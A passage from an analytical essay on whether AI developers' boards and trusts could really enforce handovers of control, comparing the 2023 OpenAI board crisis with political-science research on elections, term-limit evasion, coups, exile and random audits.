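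Direct access to staff and systems would reduce the overseer's reliance on a few allies. OpenAI's independent directors relied on a memo built largely from one executive's screenshots. If they had interviewed staff regularly, they could have checked the memo's claims without alerting Altman, and might have learned how employees would react to his removal. Evidence of such access would include a written right to question employees without a manager present and a record of how often the overseer used it. A right to read internal test results is also valuable, but the overseer needs someone who can understand them.

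A named successor should have agreed in advance to serve if the overseer dismisses the chief executive against his will. OpenAI's board had people to appoint, but Murati, its first appointee, joined the demand for Altman's return within three days. A public announcement is easy to check, but it gives the incumbent time to win the successor over or push her out. The overseer could instead keep the name private and have an outside auditor confirm that the successor has agreed, though the auditor could not confirm that she would keep her word.

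Custody of credentials means control of the passwords and digital keys that let someone run a model, copy its weights or publish on the company's website. An overseer that holds them can lock a dismissed executive out of the systems. It may also be able to stop a model with the help of a few engineers. Running the company after a handover takes the cooperation of hundreds of people, so holding credentials is better evidence that an overseer could shut systems down than that it could complete a handover. Giving an overseer credentials also creates a security risk, which the company can reduce by requiring several keyholders to act together. An outside security firm could test whether the overseer's keys work and whether management has other keys that bypass them.

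The best evidence that an overseer can use its powers is a past decision against management that was costly and that management carried out. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A record of the committee blocking a profitable product and the company complying would be much stronger evidence of real control than the clause granting that power. A lack of such decisions is hard to interpret. The overseer may be weak, it may agree with management, or management may drop plans that it expects the overseer to reject. In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) notes that Anthropic's trust "has never been stress-tested".

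### Would a rehearsed succession be good evidence?

A company could rehearse a handover. For a week, the chief executive would give up his access, the named successor would run the company, and staff and suppliers would take instructions only from her. The exercise would reveal practical problems, such as a supplier that does not recognise her signature or a key that only the chief executive holds.

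A rehearsal would reveal much less about loyalty, because employees would know that their leader had agreed to it and would return. A company whose staff would desert the successor in a real dispute could pass almost as easily as any other. If OpenAI had held such a rehearsal in October 2023, Murati might well have run the company smoothly for a week.

A more informative test would involve an order that management dislikes. The overseer might order a two-week product delay over the chief executive's objection and see whether staff comply. Staff loyal only to the chief executive would be much more likely to fail this test. But the overseer should have a genuine safety reason for the delay, since ordering one only as a test would damage the trust it needs from employees.

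Even this differs from a real succession, because staff may accept a short delay but resist losing a founder permanently. Investors and suppliers would also behave differently in a real dispute. Microsoft had no reason to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff until the board dismissed Altman, so a rehearsal limited to the company would not have included the offer that did most to defeat the board.

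## Why office-holders give up power

OpenAI's board could not make its chief executive leave, even with the law on its side. Presidents and prime ministers who lose elections often do leave, although they command an army and no higher police force can remove a national government. Political scientists have several explanations for this, which help in judging whether a developer would go through with a handover when it fell due.

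### Losing now and winning later

In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski assumes that political parties want power and feel no attachment to democracy. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The losers would gain in the short run by rebelling, but they do better by accepting the result if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss and enough to gain from it. At the end of their term, the winners can toss the coin again or refuse and face resistance. If they also do better by complying, the arrangement is self-enforcing.

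Suppose that office is worth 10 a term to a party and opposition is worth 2. The party values each term at 0.8 times the one before it, a number that economists call the discount factor. It has just lost an election and has a 0.5 chance of winning each later one. If it accepts defeat, it gets 2 this term and an average of 6 in every later term, which in total is worth

2 + (0.8 × 6) / (1 − 0.8) = 26.

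If it fights, it pays a cost of 5 and wins permanent office with probability q. Permanent office is worth 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50, and a failed fight yields nothing. The party therefore accepts defeat if

26 ≥ 50q − 5, which means q ≤ 0.62.

Even a party that would probably win a fight may accept defeat, because it expects to return to office without one.

The winner must also be willing to hold the next election. Just before that election, the future is worth 30 to it, so it will hold the election if its chance of winning a fight is at most 0.70. If every fight has a winner, the two parties' chances add up to 1. The arrangement is then safe, whichever party loses the election, as long as neither party's chance of winning a fight is above 0.62.

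A party's chance of winning an election may differ from its chance of winning a fight. The working paper *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) derives a condition for parties to accept elections in a simpler case, where being in opposition is worth nothing. If fighting would destroy a fifth of everything the parties compete for, a party with a 90% chance of winning a fight will accept elections only if it has at least a 72% chance of winning them. An unpopular party that controls the army will therefore not accept elections for long.

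Przeworski also sees voting as a way of "flexing muscles". When people are about equally strong, the vote count indicates which side would win a war, so the losers learn that they would probably lose that too. He accepts that votes are a weaker guide once fighting depends on professionals and technology. They would be weaker still if AI replaced the people whose cooperation rulers need, but they would still show who is likely to resist and what those people care about.

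### The one-way handover

If the losing party can never return to office, it gets 2 in every later term. Accepting defeat is then worth 10 instead of 26, so the party accepts only if q is at most 0.30. The party's strength and what it would lose by fighting are unchanged. Changing the other numbers in the example shows what could make up for losing the chance to return.

| The loser's situation | Value of accepting defeat | Highest chance of winning a fight at which it still accepts |
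|---|---|---|
| It can win later elections | 26 | 0.62 |
| It can never return | 10 | 0.30 |
| It can never return but gets 5 a term out of office | 25 | 0.60 |
| It can never return, and fighting costs 21 | 10 | 0.62 |
| It can never return, and office is worth only 6 a term | 10 | 0.50 |

A one-way handover also requires a stronger recipient than alternation does. For the loser to leave peacefully under alternation, the new government needs only a 38% chance of winning a fight. In a one-way handover, it needs at least 70%, so the transfer is stable mainly when the recipient already has most of the real control. This is a serious difficulty for a safety promise, which is usually meant to move power from a strong company to a much weaker body.

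The difference is larger when parties care more about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 0.61 for a party that can return and 0.25 for one that can't.

Promises of generous payments to the loser may not secure a handover, because the winner then controls the money and may stop paying. In the abstract of another version of his paper, Fearon observes that a ruling faction with an army may fight after losing an election, partly because it cannot rely on promises of later payment. He finds that a party system can restore self-enforcing democracy if parties can return to office, though voters then have less control over politicians.

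Przeworski gives a related reason for parties to alternate in office instead of agreeing once on how to divide the spoils. No contract can cover every situation, so someone has to decide what it leaves open. A permanent ruler could use those decisions to weaken everyone else until they could no longer enforce the contract. A party that expects its own turn in office has some protection against this.

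A company that fought to keep power would go to court, withhold passwords or encourage staff to threaten to resign. The handover promised in OpenAI's Charter would be one-way, or close to it, because a rival that reached AGI first with OpenAI's help would have little reason to let OpenAI lead again. A founder whom a trust dismisses may also be unable to return. The founders of Anthropic would lose less if its Class F share ended, since they would lose votes but could keep their ordinary shares. Property that an incumbent already holds is safer compensation than a pension that depends on a successor.

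A handover with a return date would be easier to sustain. If an incumbent were certain to regain office permanently after two terms, accepting the handover would be worth 35.6, and the limit would rise to 0.81. A government could similarly take over a developer's training decisions for a fixed period. It would have to give the power back afterwards, and the developer would have to believe that it will. A temporary transfer is also little use if the danger that prompted it is permanent.

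### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The worked example sets the cost of fighting at 5. In practice, this cost depends on how many people resist an incumbent who refuses to leave. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats resistance as a coordination problem among citizens. In Weingast's model, as Fearon summarises it, a sovereign can violate the rights of one or both of two groups. Each group then decides whether to challenge the sovereign, which is costly and succeeds only if both groups do it.

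Suppose the sovereign takes 3 from group A this term and leaves group B alone. B would lose 2 by joining A in a challenge. If B stays out, A will not help B in future, and the sovereign can take 3 from B in every later term. At a discount factor of 0.8, those later losses are equivalent to losing 12 today, so B should join. But if B expects A not to take part, B would lose 2 by challenging and gain nothing. Either pattern can last, so two countries whose citizens want exactly the same things could differ in whether their ruler is restrained.

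The groups only need to agree on which acts call for a joint response, even if they do not share values. A written constitution can help by giving them the same list of those acts. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, a commentary on this work, adds that limits on what a government may do also lower the stakes, so people have less reason to use force to keep the other side out. The last row of the table shows the same effect.

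Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to law in general. They consider how ordinary people, without a central authority, could enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation or damaging an offender's reputation. People would need a shared standard for what deserves punishment and an institution that can state it explicitly. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this works only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, openness and stability. They admit they do not yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

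A company's staff, customers and suppliers can punish its leaders in these ways, but they may also punish whoever tries to remove those leaders. In November 2023, a letter from OpenAI's employees showed each of them that hundreds of others would leave too, while the board's explanation was too vague for them to recognise and agree on a violation.

Exact wording therefore helps with enforcement as well as verification. If a handover clause names a panel, a finding and a deadline, employees can agree in advance that a chief executive who ignores the finding is breaking the rules. They may still side with him, but not because they are unsure who is in the right.

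### Elections as a public signal

Fearon thinks Przeworski's account leaves elections unexplained. If the threat of revolt is enough to make rulers leave, a coin toss would do as well as a vote. If the spoils can be divided, a ruler could simply give each side its share every year. Przeworski's point about incomplete contracts is one answer, and Fearon's own concerns what citizens can see.

In Fearon's model, a ruler divides public resources among many citizens and keeps whatever is left. Citizens can remove her if enough of them protest. If everyone sees the whole division, they can agree to revolt whenever she cheats anyone. But if each citizen sees only his own share, someone who receives nothing cannot tell what others received. Fearon shows that if, in addition, outsiders can see a protest only when at least two people join it, the ruler keeps everything in any stable outcome without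 protests.

If a ruler cancels an election whose date is fixed, all citizens know it on the same day, and each knows that the others know. If she holds the election, the count combines what citizens have separately learned about her conduct. If she then loses and stays in office, she breaks a rule in public, as she would have by cancelling the election. The published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), keeps the electoral calendar and known rules central to the explanation.

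Elections also make some revolts unnecessary. Suppose citizens can't distinguish theft from bad luck, and bad luck strikes one term in ten. Without elections, they would have to revolt in every bad term to deter theft, so even an honest ruler would face a revolt one term in ten. With elections, they can vote her out and revolt only if she refuses to go. An honest ruler still sometimes loses office because of bad luck, but citizens don't have to revolt to remove her.

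A public signal can also help an incumbent. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) treats an election result only as information about the incumbent's popularity. If citizens know enough about one another's preferences, a close result can lead them to coordinate either on mass protest or on support for the incumbent.

Fearon identifies gradual cheating as the main weakness of elections. A ruler can ban one candidate, put pressure on a television station and pad the vote in a few districts, with no single step blatant enough to start a revolt. Independent observers can help by announcing that the steps add up to fraud. Fearon cites Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent did almost 6% worse on average at the stations with observers.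 Observer groups can also confuse matters if they reach different verdicts.

Most developers' promises have no equivalent of an election date. The condition in OpenAI's Charter could be met without any public event. A developer could fix this by requiring an outside panel to publish a finding every 1 March on whether its condition has been met. If nothing appeared by 2 March, employees and journalists would know something was wrong, even if they understood nothing about the tests. Management could still gradually undermine the panel by choosing friendlier members, much as a ruler packs an electoral commission.

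### What happens to leaders afterwards

The worked example assumes that a loser who complies can live safely in opposition. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) examined how 2,130 leaders from 164 countries fared between 1919 and 2003. He counted exits as regular, including election defeats and retirements, if they followed the country's rules or conventions. Most irregular exits involved force or the threat of it, as in coups and revolts. He recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving.

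About 8% of leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after a regular exit, compared with 80% after an irregular one. Of those who left irregularly, 41% went into exile, 22% were imprisoned and 18% were killed (the figures don't add up to 80% because of rounding). On these figures, leaders have a strong reason to leave before they are forced out.

The 8% figure is probably too low for the leaders who matter most here. A president with nothing to hide is more likely to retire on time, while one who expects prison may stay in office until a coup removes him. The one-year limit also leaves out later trials. The risk also varies by region. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that since the end of the Cold War, 23% of deposed rulers in sub-Saharan Africa had gone into exile, about 8% had been jailed, and 5% had been killed.

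Harsh punishment encourages leaders to leave office only if leaving lets them avoid it. Suppose that, in the one-way example, a failed fight brings a punishment worth −20. A loser who could leave safely would accept defeat if its chance of winning a fight were at most 0.50. If a peaceful exit brought the same punishment, the limit would be only 0.21.

Leaders who do not expect to be safe after leaving office may take great risks to stay in power. Goemans argues in earlier work that German and Russian leaders continued the First World War, even when they realised they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them after losing office.

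Exile used to be the usual way out for rulers leaving power. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls it a "golden parachute", citing Ferdinand Marcos, who left the Philippines for Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier, who left Haiti for the French Riviera. When Yahya Jammeh left the Gambia for Equatorial Guinea in January 2017, he received extensive assurances of safety. According to *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017), he chose Equatorial Guinea because it was a dictatorship outside the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, so its protection was likely to last.

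Safe exits reward wrongdoing and deny victims a trial. They may encourage the next ruler to abuse power, because he learns that he can steal or kill and then retire comfortably. An exiled leader may also cause trouble from abroad, a possibility that *I'll Be Back?* investigates. Supporters of safe exits reply that the alternative may be war. The same article quotes Stephen Solarz, an American congressman who had criticised Marcos's human rights record. He thought that if avoiding massive bloodshed required giving Marcos asylum, it was "a price worth paying".

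The reply is persuasive once a leader is armed and cornered, but it does little to address the worry about the next ruler. Limiting the guarantee can reduce that problem, for example by applying it only to leaders who leave office by a certain date, excluding the worst crimes, or letting the state recover stolen money. But each limit also makes the offer less attractive to the leaders most likely to fight.

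Guarantees are also time-inconsistent. A new government will promise a dictator almost anything to get him to leave, but may prefer to prosecute him once he has gone. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin, who fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators blamed the threat of international prosecution for Gaddafi's refusal to leave. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether the commentators were right, but host countries cannot control an international court, which makes promises of immunity harder to believe.

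Company founders who give up control may fear lawsuits, lost shares or a ban on working in the field. An outsider assessing a handover clause should ask what the departing executives would keep and who could take it away later. Paying their legal costs for honest mistakes could make them more willing to leave. But if the payments also covered fraud or a deliberate breach of the safety promise, they would remove part of the penalty meant to make the promise credible.

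### Norms, income and party organisation

All three models explain compliance by self-interest, but leaders may also leave because they think it is right, or because defeated leaders customarily do. Hadfield and Weingast cite research that people are more likely to obey legal rules if they believe the rules treat them fairly. Przeworski, in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, considers cultural explanations highly unlikely and self-interest sufficient. Even if self-interest would be enough to make leaders comply, it may not be why they do, because a leader who benefits from complying may also believe it is right.

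Besley and Persson (2016), in *Democratic Values and Institutions*, combine the two accounts. In their model, some citizens value constraints on rulers enough to rebel to defend them, and the proportion of these citizens changes over time. Even an entirely selfish ruler can leave office, because these citizens' values make staying dangerous.

To separate a leader's own norms from self-interest, researchers should look for cases in which the leader would have benefited from staying. A president who leaves although the army would back him, few people would protest and he has no prospect of returning is evidence for norms. If leaders comply out of self-interest, compliance should weaken soon after the odds change, for instance when the army changes sides or a new law bars the losing party from future elections. Compliance based on habits and beliefs should change more slowly. Researchers can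 also study leaders who reach a term limit, because these leaders cannot expect to win the next election themselves.

Wealth has the clearest statistical connection with lasting democracy. In the data Przeworski used in 1999, a democracy with income per person below $1,000 a year had an expected lifespan of about eight years, and one between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, where income per person was $6,055. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

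Przeworski (2005) treats this as compatible with his theory. In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, he argues that people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy. In the worked example, this is like increasing the losses from fighting. Income could also be a proxy for something else, such as education or better-run courts.

Fearon doubts that slow economic change explains why democracy spreads. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of countries that were democratic rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 transitions, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that so many countries crossed an income threshold at once, and he finds it more plausible that people copied successful protests elsewhere. But his evidence is about when democracies begin, while Przeworski's is about how long they last, so both could be right. If income itself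 matters, a severe recession should make a country's leaders more likely to reject defeat, even when their election prospects and the voting rules stay the same.

Party organisation can get around the one-way problem. A defeated prime minister may never hold office again, but her party can, and its younger members want a chance to win next time. They have reason to abandon her if she damages the party by refusing to leave. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that leaders gain from organising supporters who can bring them down, because a leader whom nobody can punish has trouble persuading followers that he will reward them later.

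If this account is right, leaders of strong parties should leave more readily than equally popular leaders whose parties depend on them personally. Senior party members should also be among the first to demand that a defeated leader go. If the decision depends instead on leaders' own prospects, the party's strength should make little difference once leaders can no longer run.

AI developers have little that corresponds to a political party waiting for its next turn in office. Senior managers might play that part if they expected to keep their jobs and shares under a new chief executive, since they would then lose much less than the departing one. In 2023, however, OpenAI's staff could follow Altman to Microsoft instead of staying under a new chief executive. Habit is unlikely to help either, because a company that expects to use a clause only once gets no practice in honouring it.

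## What the record of transfers and term limits shows

Countries that hold regular elections get practice in handing over power, and practice seems to help. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) examined about 3,000 elections held since 1788. On average, countries held nine elections before power first passed peacefully from one party to another. The second handover took only 3.4 more elections, and the third 2.3. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had such a handover.

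### What a first handover proves

*The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski, 2021) divides each country's history into spells, periods in which elections followed the rules without interruption. A coup, a civil war or another major breach of the constitution ends a spell. The data for 1820 to 2008 contain 423 spells.

| Changes of party so far | Spells that got this far | Broke down before the next change | Share |
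|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 | 51% |
| 1 | 156 | 26 | 17% |
| 2 | 102 | 13 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a "two-turnover test" for new democracies. A country passes once the winners of its first election have lost a later one and left office, and their successors have done the same. Passing does not make a country safe, since 24 of the 102 spells that reached two changes of party later broke down. Germany's ended in 1933 after three changes, Chile's in 1973 after five and Italy's in 1922 after six. The spells include nineteenth-century elections in which few people could vote, so they are only a rough guide to modern democracies.

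*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) mentions the disputed "Botswana Rule", under which a country counts as a democracy only if power has changed parties. A country can fail this test even if its government would leave after losing, because the government may never have lost. Botswana's ruling party won every election from independence in 1966 until 2024, when it lost and left within days. Before then, nobody could tell from the election results whether it would leave. Likewise, nobody can tell from a developer's record whether it will keep a promise whose trigger has never occurred.

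The percentages in the table could fall because fragile countries drop out, even if no country learns to comply from earlier handovers. If half of all countries are fragile, with a 50% chance of breaking down before each handover, and the rest have a 5% chance, the breakdown rate among the remaining countries falls from 28% before the first handover to 21% before the second and 15% before the third.

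Przeworski tries to account for such differences by controlling for income and each country's electoral history. With these controls, each past handover is associated with a predicted risk of breakdown about 0.1 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points lower to almost no difference. The effect of practice in handing over power could therefore be modest or negligible.

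The American election of 2020 also made Przeworski doubt how much such data can predict. His model, based on income and past handovers, put the chance of a constitutional breakdown at about one in a billion. Power did change hands, but the loser refused to concede, a crowd invaded Congress, and 40,000 troops surrounded the inauguration. Przeworski suspects, but does not claim to have shown, that political polarisation had gone beyond the range in which the old patterns held. The stakes in a contest over very powerful AI could be even further outside that range.

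Milan Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015) found that the risk that a democracy will end in a coup drops sharply after roughly two decades, but found no similar drop in the risk that its elected leader will take over. The second risk is closer to that of a chief executive refusing to honour a handover clause.

### Presidents at the end of their last term

A presidential term limit is unusually easy to check. It requires a named person to leave on a date known years ahead, which leaves little room to argue about whether the handover is due.

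Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, compared the limits in constitutions with the time that leaders actually served. Of the 352 leaders who had reached the end of their permitted time since 1875, 89 (25%) tried to stay and 71 succeeded. Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 terms that expired in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018, and found 60 attempts to stay (26%). They put the share at about a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their term, perhaps because some of the others had left early. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried.

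Versteeg and colleagues sorted the 60 attempts by their main method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of the 60 attempts involved openly ignoring the constitution. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again. Both chambers approved the amendment by the required three quarters, and 98.9% of voters supported it in a referendum. Kagame then said he could "only accept". Someone checking only whether Rwanda had followed its own rules would have found no breach, and the same is true of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

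Open defiance used to be more common. Among the 89 attempts since 1875, Ginsburg and colleagues counted five in which the leader suspended the constitution or staged a coup, and another 15 in which he disregarded the term limit or his method was unclear. Leaders who use legal means also tend to gain less extra time. Those who amended the constitution typically gained about four years, compared with six for those who replaced it and ten for those who suspended it.

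Popular resistance stopped most of the recent attempts that failed. Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 met opposition the president had not expected. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. After the Senate approved the amendment, protesters burned part of the Congress building, and one of them died in clashes with the police. The Catholic Church also opposed the plan, and Cartes announced in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. In Burkina Faso, prominent allies of President Blaise Compaoré had left to form their own party before crowds set fire to parliament and drove him from power in 2014.

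Courts did much less. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, but no other national court in the data stopped an attempt. Courts helped the president in 30% of successful attempts. An outsider assessing a handover clause should therefore ask both which court would hear the case and who would mobilise if the incumbent ignored the clause. People may also mobilise in support of the incumbent, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

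These success rates cover only presidents who chose to try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues rightly do not count this as an attempt, but it means that more presidents would like to stay than try to, and that an average president would probably succeed less often than the two thirds in the table. Leaders who first won power democratically made 46 of the 60 attempts, so a fair election at the start is not much of a guarantee that they will leave on time.

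Leaders who took office in a democracy still overstayed considerably less often, in 15 of 160 cases since 1875, compared with 56 of 192 elsewhere. Ginsburg and colleagues say they cannot tell why. Democracies may choose people who are more willing to leave, or their citizens and elites may be readier to punish those who overstay. The difference matters to a developer's trustees, because the first explanation is a reason to choose the chief executive carefully and the second is a reason to prepare others to resist one who won't leave.

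### Making a limit harder to escape

Under Bolivia's 1880 constitution, any change to the president's term applied only to his successors, so an incumbent could not benefit from it. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for a handover clause, so that its current leaders could loosen the clause only for their successors.

Honduras had a harsher rule. Under its constitution, an official who proposed changing the ban on re-election lost office immediately and could not hold another for ten years. In June 2009, soldiers took President Manuel Zelaya out of the country over a planned referendum that his opponents saw as a first step towards ending the limit. Many governments refused to recognise the next elected president. The limit survived, but the country went through a constitutional crisis over a vote that Zelaya said could not have benefited him.

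After the 2011 uprising, Tunisia made its two-term limit for presidents impossible to amend. In 2022, President Kais Saied replaced the whole constitution. The new one also limits presidents to two terms, but the episode shows that a ban on amending a clause does not protect it when the whole constitution is replaced.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, favour term limits that force presidents out for a time but let them return later. They argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to comply if they can hope to come back, and that rivals can gain strength while they are out of office. This fits the theory that one-way handovers are the hardest to sustain. But Vladimir Putin complied with such a rule in 2008 without giving up real control. He made Dmitry Medvedev president, governed as prime minister, and returned to the presidency in 2012. A temporary exit is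 therefore useful only if the incumbent gives up power as well as the title.

### Succession rules in autocracies

An autocracy can also replace its leaders regularly without giving up power. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) supplied eleven presidents in a row between 1938 and 2000. They won multiparty elections, but critics accused the party of buying votes and controlling the media. An outsider who counted only changes of president would have seen orderly rotation and missed that the same party stayed in power throughout.

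Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that one reason for autocrats to accept term limits is to give ambitious rivals inside the regime hope that they may get a turn. Research on succession rules supports the general idea. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, in *Countering Coups* (2017), found that dictatorships with established succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. Anne Meng, in *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), found that autocracies with constitutional rules for succession were more likely to pass on power peacefully.

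Both studies compare regimes that chose their own rules. A dictator who already controls his rivals may be more willing to name a successor, so his security could explain both the rule and the calm that follows. A succession rule also settles who takes over, which helps most when a leader dies or falls ill, but it does little to make a healthy leader leave. Similarly, a developer that names a successor to its chief executive makes a handover more orderly but no more likely.

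### Soldiers who promise to leave

Niger's term limit required President Mamadou Tandja to leave office in 2009. When the Constitutional Court tried to stop him from extending his term, he took emergency powers and forced the change through. Soldiers removed him in February 2010, and their leader, General Salou Djibo, scheduled elections and held them as promised. Goemans (2014) notes in *A coup for democracy?* that Djibo did so only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

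Niger was not unusual for its time. In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), Goemans and Marinov studied more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Before 1990, most successful coup leaders kept power for themselves. Afterwards, 74% of coups led to competitive elections within five years. The published version, *Coups and Democracy* (2013), also reports that elections followed a majority of the later coups.

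Goemans and Marinov attribute this to foreign aid. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries had few alternatives to Western donors, who began to withhold aid from new regimes that did not hold elections. They found that after the Cold War, countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner after a coup, but found no such relationship before 1990. This comparison is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because coup plotters in Africa or Latin America did not cause the Soviet collapse.

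The same pressure also changed who attempted coups. A plotter who expects to have to hold an election gains little from seizing power if voters would choose policies he dislikes. Goemans and Marinov argue that such plotters stopped trying, which would help explain why coups became rarer. If so, the 74% partly reflects plotters who did not much mind holding an election, and it overstates donors' power to make an unwilling plotter hold one.

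Mali shows how quickly such a record can go out of date. After soldiers seized power there in March 2012, the Monkey Cage blog post *Coups and Democracy* (2012) cited the research as grounds for optimism, because Mali depended on Western aid. Mali elected a president the next year, but soldiers overthrew him in August 2020. The new junta promised an 18-month transition, with elections in February 2022. Colonel Assimi Goïta staged a second coup in May 2021, and the junta did not hold the elections on time. Under sanctions from the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, it promised a presidential election for February 2024, then postponed it indefinitely. In July 2025, the transitional legislature gave Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election.

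In Guinea, Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé in September 2021, a year after Condé had used a new constitution to run for a third term. The junta's charter barred its members from standing in the elections that would end its rule. The junta later agreed with ECOWAS on a two-year timetable ending in December 2024, but missed the deadline. In September 2025, voters approved a new constitution without the ban on junta candidates. Doumbouya stood for president that December and won.

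Mali fits the aid explanation fairly well, because its junta had turned to Russia for support and Western donors had less to threaten it with. Guinea fits less well, because it stayed on better terms with Western governments. Guinea also shows a weakness in measuring success by whether an election takes place within five years. Its election met that deadline, and anyone who considered it competitive despite the absence of leading opponents would have to record a success, even though the junta had broken its promise about who could stand. To judge whether a promised exit has happened, an outsider needs the original text of the promise, including its conditions on who takes over.

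### Audits chosen by lottery

Selection is much less of a problem when a lottery decides whom to inspect. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2008) compared mayors whose audit results came out before the 2004 elections with those whose results came out afterwards. Because the order of the audits was random, the two groups should have been alike on average.

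Publishing the audit findings before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points where auditors had reported two corrupt violations. The reduction was about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news. Publishing a finding therefore has more effect if someone reports it to the people who can act on it.

In a later study with Eric Avis, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. They found about 8% less corruption in the previously audited municipalities and attribute most of the difference to fear of legal penalties. That is a modest reduction for a programme with random selection, possible prosecution and auditors whom the mayors did not pay.

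The findings concern the misuse of money, not a refusal to leave office, so they are more relevant to checking a halt than to enforcing a handover. If a lottery chose which of a developer's data centres to inspect and when, the developer could not time inspections for when it was ready, and the public would get a fair sample of its conduct.

### Observers and displaced cheating

Susan Hyde's study of election observers in Armenia has a similar advantage, because the observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. But it can't show how much fraud they prevented nationwide, because cheating may have moved to other stations.

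Suppose there are ten stations, each with 100 false votes, and observers visit five. Each visit prevents 60 false votes at that station, but party workers move 30 of them to a station without observers. The observed stations now have 40 false votes each and the others have 130. This gap of 90 overstates the effect of each visit, which reduced the national total by only 30.

In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln tested whether observers prevent irregularities or move them elsewhere. During voter registration in Ghana in 2008, they randomly assigned observers to whole areas and to individual registration centres. Observers reduced irregularities at the centres they visited, but some appeared to move to centres nearby. Similarly, if an inspector can visit only some of a developer's data centres and computing activity falls at those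 sites, she also needs to know whether it has risen elsewhere.

### Which regularities survive

Most of this evidence comes from leaders and countries that selected themselves into the data. Some patterns hold up anyway, with different degrees of confidence:

- At least a quarter of leaders who reach a fixed limit try to stay. Two datasets covering different periods give nearly the same share, and selection makes it a minimum, because leaders who expect to fail do not try.
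- Incumbents now usually evade a limit by changing the rules. This pattern is strong for presidents since 2000.
- Broad resistance stops more attempts than courts do. The ranking is clear, but resistance may succeed mainly against presidents who were already weak, so organising it elsewhere might achieve less.
- Deadlines set by the people who must leave are unreliable unless someone else can make delay costly. The change after the Cold War supports this, although the plotters changed along with the pressure.
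- Inspection that the inspected party cannot schedule improves conduct somewhat. This has the best evidence of cause and effect, but the measured gains are modest and some of the misconduct moves out of sight.
- Countries that have handed over power before are more likely to do so again. As a prediction this is sound within the range of past experience, but how much of it comes from practice remains uncertain.

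## Company rules compared with a constitutional order

The evidence about presidents and prime ministers comes from countries with constitutions. A developer's chief executive works under a certificate of incorporation, which, like a constitution, sets out how people gain and lose office. But a working constitution does more than list rules.

### What a constitutional order adds

Nearly every government has written rules, including those that rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient. A constitutional order adds four things:

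- Limits that the ruler cannot change alone. After 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of its loans.
- Courts and armed forces that do not answer to the ruler personally. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term although he was a popular president.
- Public knowledge of violations, so that people can recognise one at the same time and respond together.
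- Members with a right to take part, such as citizens who can vote, stand for office and bring a case to court.

Entrenched rules, legislatures and courts are each weak without the others. When Kais Saied replaced Tunisia's constitution and its unamendable term limit, he had already suspended parliament, and nobody had set up the constitutional court that might have stopped him.

An AI developer has parts of this, usually borrowed from the state in which it operates.

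| | Constitutional democracy | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
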